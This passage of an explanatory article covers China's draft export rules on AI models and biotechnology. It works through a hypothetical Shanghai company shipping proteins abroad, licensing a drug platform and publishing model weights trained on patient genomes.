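It is harder to tell whether the model rules are meant to help China compete or to prevent misuse. Size and ranking measure a model's commercial importance better than its danger. A commentary in The Indian Express treats the whole draft as a tool of competition, because the draft also covers chip design and large computing clusters, which it says carry no misuse risk, and puts solar power and biotechnology in the same package. Yet the exemption for access through the developer's servers serves both aims, since the developer keeps the weights and can refuse a dangerous request. Automatic licences for open release serve neither, because they let a company give its technology to everyone, including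 people who would misuse it. They fit a third aim, getting the rest of the world to use Chinese AI.

President Xi has argued that the two aims belong together. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, he called protecting intellectual property a matter of national security. That view may explain how the ministries can ban the sale of a drug platform under principles that never mention industry. It also makes it harder for companies to predict which deals officials will stop.

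### The Shanghai company sends its work abroad

Suppose the company first ships a vial of its best protein to a laboratory in Boston. If the protein is an ordinary new drug candidate, it is not on any control list and does not need a dual-use licence. If it includes part of a listed toxin, the company has to check whether the entry covers fragments, and may need a licence and a promise from the laboratory about how it will use the protein. A newly designed toxin might not match any entry, in which case the catch-all rule would apply only if the company knew or should have known of the danger, or if officials had warned it. Patient samples come under the rules on human genetic resources.

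Next, the company licenses its drug discovery method to a foreign partner. The new biomedical entries cover cell and gene therapies and siRNA drugs, but according to The National Law Review, they do not name antibodies. A protein drug therefore probably falls outside them, but the company should check the older entry on producing biotechnological drugs before it hands over a manufacturing process.

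The answer changes if the company has built a reusable platform that delivers the gene for its protein to patients, instead of the protein. It could still license the platform abroad after registering the deal, but under the draft it could not sell it. A permanent, exclusive licence that left the company with no right to use its own platform would be risky. Wang Han, a lawyer quoted by Yicai, expects officials to examine such a contract closely as a disguised sale. The National Law Review finds nothing in the announcement that treats a licence as a sale merely because it is exclusive or permanent, but it also advises care. If the American fund bought 60% of the company, the change of control would itself require registration, even if no files left Shanghai.

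Finally, the company publishes its model's weights. The draft's thresholds for size and computing power do not affect it, and it could dispute the ranking test. Its training data are the main uncertainty. If officials classed the genomes of its 2,000 patients as important data, the 0.1% exception might not help. At about 3 billion letters each, those genomes contain 6 trillion letters, so the company would need more than 6,000 trillion letters of training data in total to stay below 0.1%, far more than developers of genome models have used. Training only on the parts of the genomes that code for proteins, and removing duplicates, would make the patients' share much smaller.

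Even then, the likely result is an automatic licence. End-user promises have been central to biological export control since 2002, but they cannot work for a public download because the company never learns who the users are. According to ChinaTalk, the ministries' registration form covers the recipient, the intended use and the secrecy grade. ChinaTalk describes no item about what else a model could design.
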